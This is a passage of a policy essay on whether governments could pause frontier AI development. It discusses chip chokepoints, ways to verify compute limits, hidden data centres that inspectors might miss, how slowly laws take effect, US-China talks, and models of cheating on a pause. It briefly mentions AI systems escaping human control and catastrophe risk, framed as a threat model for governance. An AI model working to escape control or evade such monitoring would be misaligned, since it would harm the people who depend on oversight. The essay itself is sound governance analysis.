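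There are few actors for now because few firms can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms make the memory they need. A few governments could therefore monitor or halt production.

AI's economic weight makes political leaders less likely to want a reversal. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over the spying scandal in November, and that the board reinstated him after Trump and Vance pressed it to. An administration that cares this much about who runs a chipmaker will be slow to shrink that company's market, although it did tighten export rules that same month.

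Past bans helped even when they came late, but a late limit on AI might not, because a law cannot bring back AI systems that have escaped human control. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If so, a stop in month 14 would still avoid most of the danger, but a stop in month 17 would avoid much less.

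### Could governments verify a limit on computing?

Governments can enforce a limit on training only if they can find the computers and check what is running on them. Researchers are more hopeful about checking known computers than about finding hidden ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to check whether states are complying with an agreement. Three depend on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each could eventually provide evidence without the others. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware until engineers solve several hard problems. Scher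 and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in, but that most technical tools need years of work.

Finding hidden computers is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's computing power by the equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A site equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A site equal to 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and one equal to 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a state is hiding a site, inspectors cannot rule out one equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and that perhaps a million of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips have no known owner.

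How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement bans. The illustration below assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly 40% of its peak speed, and that the site runs continuously.

| Size of training run, in calculations | Where the figure comes from | Time needed by 10,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in one draft treaty | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | Ban in another proposal; the EU's line for systemic risk | 1 month |
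| 10²⁶ | Biden's reporting rule | 9½ months |
| 10²⁷ | Ban in two other proposals | 8 years |

A ban at 10²⁷ would therefore be fairly safe against a site of this size, unlike a ban at 10²⁴. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the agreement would become harder to enforce over time.

Restricting research would slow this, but research is even harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster that small. But researchers need many more chips to test whether an idea works at full scale. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties could cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between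 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

Secrecy could also prevent inspections that are technically possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever done so. An AI agreement would probably resemble the 1963 treaty, covering the largest training runs, which governments can see, while small-scale research continued much as underground tests did.

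### The pace of AI and the pace of law

Past reversals took a long time to affect what companies or armies did. More than nine years passed between the Castle Bravo test and the test ban. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the paper on the Antarctic ozone hole, and American companies could keep making CFCs until the end of 1995. Even England's ban on indoor smoking, which followed a sudden vote, took more than sixteen months to come into force.

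In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. As an illustration, take a law that, like most of the SAFE AI Act, takes effect 18 months after it passes:

18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings

2^4.5 ≈ 23

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, AI would go from completing two-hour tasks when the law passed to completing 45-hour tasks when the limits began 18 months later. A 28-month delay, as with the ozone treaty, would allow seven doublings, or 128-fold growth. If task length doubled every eight months instead, the 18-month delay would allow only about fivefold growth.

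The measure has serious limits. It records how long a skilled person would need for tasks, mostly in software, that an AI completes at a fixed success rate, so an AI that scores 45 hours would still fail some tasks of that length. METR, the research group that devised the measure, considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the illustration goes well past that. The trend may also slow, and an AI that can do tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous. The calculation still shows that a law written for one year's models may take effect on very different ones.

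Companies may also change course before a law binds them. Johnson Wax gave up CFC spray cans three years before the federal ban. An AI developer that expected limits in 18 months could do the same. It could also rush to train its largest model first, as all three nuclear powers rushed through tests before the 1958 moratorium.

### What governments and companies can do within days

Some restrictions can take effect long before a law passes. After the Fukushima accident, Merkel's temporary suspension came more than three months before the German parliament voted for a permanent phase-out of nuclear power. A quick temporary order on AI could pause development while legislators wrote a better law.

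American officials can already act this quickly on chips. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres took effect three days after the department announced it, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It covers shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Export controls block new shipments without affecting chips that companies have already installed, so they slow a rival over months. They are also easy to loosen. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

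Companies can stop fastest, as OpenAI did in August and September, but they also decide when to start again. Ordering all of them to stop would require a power that Congress has only discussed. The AI Kill Switch Act would also make developers "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their systems, according to Crowell & Moring. Without that, even a willing company might be unable to obey an emergency order quickly. The fast tools are therefore useful mainly to governments that have prepared them, and by December 2026 the United States had prepared its tools against China better than those against its own companies.

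### What China and other governments have said and done

The United States and China began formal talks on AI risk in 2026, but neither agreed to limit development. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry called it a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and confirmed that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had established the dialogue and expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

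Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

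Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military operations that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting produced no major breakthrough and that China was threatening to retaliate over the new chip rule. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

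Optimists can compare the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. But negotiators had already been working on that ban for five years, and American and Chinese officials have no comparable draft agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA.

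Xi gave up little by saying this. A country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down, and he asked for coordination, not for limits on training. Baker and colleagues report that China, like the United States, has backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. Still, his call for coordination weakens the claim that American restraint is pointless because China would never negotiate. Neither government is known to have proposed a mutual limit, so nobody has tested whether the other would accept one.

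The European Union can regulate frontier models only in its own market, so it has little power over a model that an American or Chinese company trains and uses internally.

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI could endanger everyone, the Associated Press reported. The council can act quickly when its members agree. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, it required every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and Trump has said he opposes global rules.

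### Would one country's reversal be enough?

If China or the European Union restrained its own developers, the leading American companies would carry on. An American reversal would matter much more, because those companies set the pace and others copy them.

Gan models a follower that is six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for 12 months.

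If these numbers were right, the United States could get almost all the benefit of a one-year pause without China. A longer pause would need both countries, because a leader that paused alone for more than a year would fall behind. But Gan chose the inputs as a scenario, and the results also assume that all danger ends once the first country finishes development. If both countries pause for two years, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under that assumption, but 79% if the danger continues until the other country also finishes.

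American control of chips could extend the delay beyond a year. Scher and Thiergart suggest the United States might not need an international agreement, at least for a while, if it kept its lead through strong export controls and protected its models from theft. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne, but McGuire thinks China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up. An American reversal alone would probably delay the most dangerous systems by a year or more, but not prevent them.

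### How a pause weakens over time

Governments have evaded or dropped many restrictions. The Soviet Union evaded restrictions on biological weapons, and Trump dropped Biden's order on AI. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. It stopped funding some gain-of-function research in October 2014 and resumed in December 2017 with a new review process.

The ozone treaty shows that a ban can also last despite cheating. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Air samples had exposed the cheating without anyone inspecting the factories, but AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

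An AI pause has another weakness if companies keep buying chips. Gan shows this with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 1 if its rival does. If q is the chance of discovery in time, a cheat gets q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 on average, which is no better than the 2.5 from a mutual pause once q reaches about 32%.

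The rival has to discover the cheating before the cheat catches up with it. As chips accumulate, a secret project can catch up faster, so inspectors have to work harder for the same 32% and monitoring costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, since that is what each gains from pausing instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Still worth paying? |
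|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

In this example the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never enter the agreement. An agreement between two countries with similar computing power would end sooner. These times depend on the invented payoffs, but with any payoffs, a pause that lets chip stocks grow becomes harder to police, even if nobody cheats. Some proposals therefore cap chip production too.

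The extra chips would also speed up the restart. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the speed of research grows with its square root. After a two-year pause, laboratories would have 16 times as much computing power, could do research four times as fast, and would still have all their earlier knowledge. Safety researchers could also use the delay. In the model, each year of safety work cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A pause with no safety research would mostly postpone the race and make it faster once it resumed.

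The ability to restart also helps keep a pause in place, because it deters cheating. After the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing in 1961, the United States took more than seven months to follow. When the Senate considered the test ban in 1963, the Kennedy administration promised the Joint Chiefs that it would stay ready to resume atmospheric testing. An AI agreement would need a similar balance. Destroying the chips would make a restart slow and cheating tempting, but if governments left every chip running, a pause could end in a week.

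### Does a temporary reversal refute lock-in?

People who think AI's course is open can reply that even a partial or temporary reversal would prove their point. If a coalition formed and halted the largest training runs for two years, the claim of political lock-in would be false, even if the next president lifted the halt.

This is right if the halt changes something substantial. OpenAI's two-week pause was too short to do that, but a two-year halt that gave safety researchers time to work probably would, because AI systems would be different when development resumed.

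A temporary reversal doesn't show that a second one will be possible. After the 1958 moratorium collapsed, the nuclear powers tested more than ever, but they also returned to a negotiation that had already settled much of what a treaty would need. Governments could return to AI negotiations with a similar head start if the first pause produced working inspections and a draft agreement. If it produced only more chips and a faster race, they might have less time to act on the next alarm than they had on the first.
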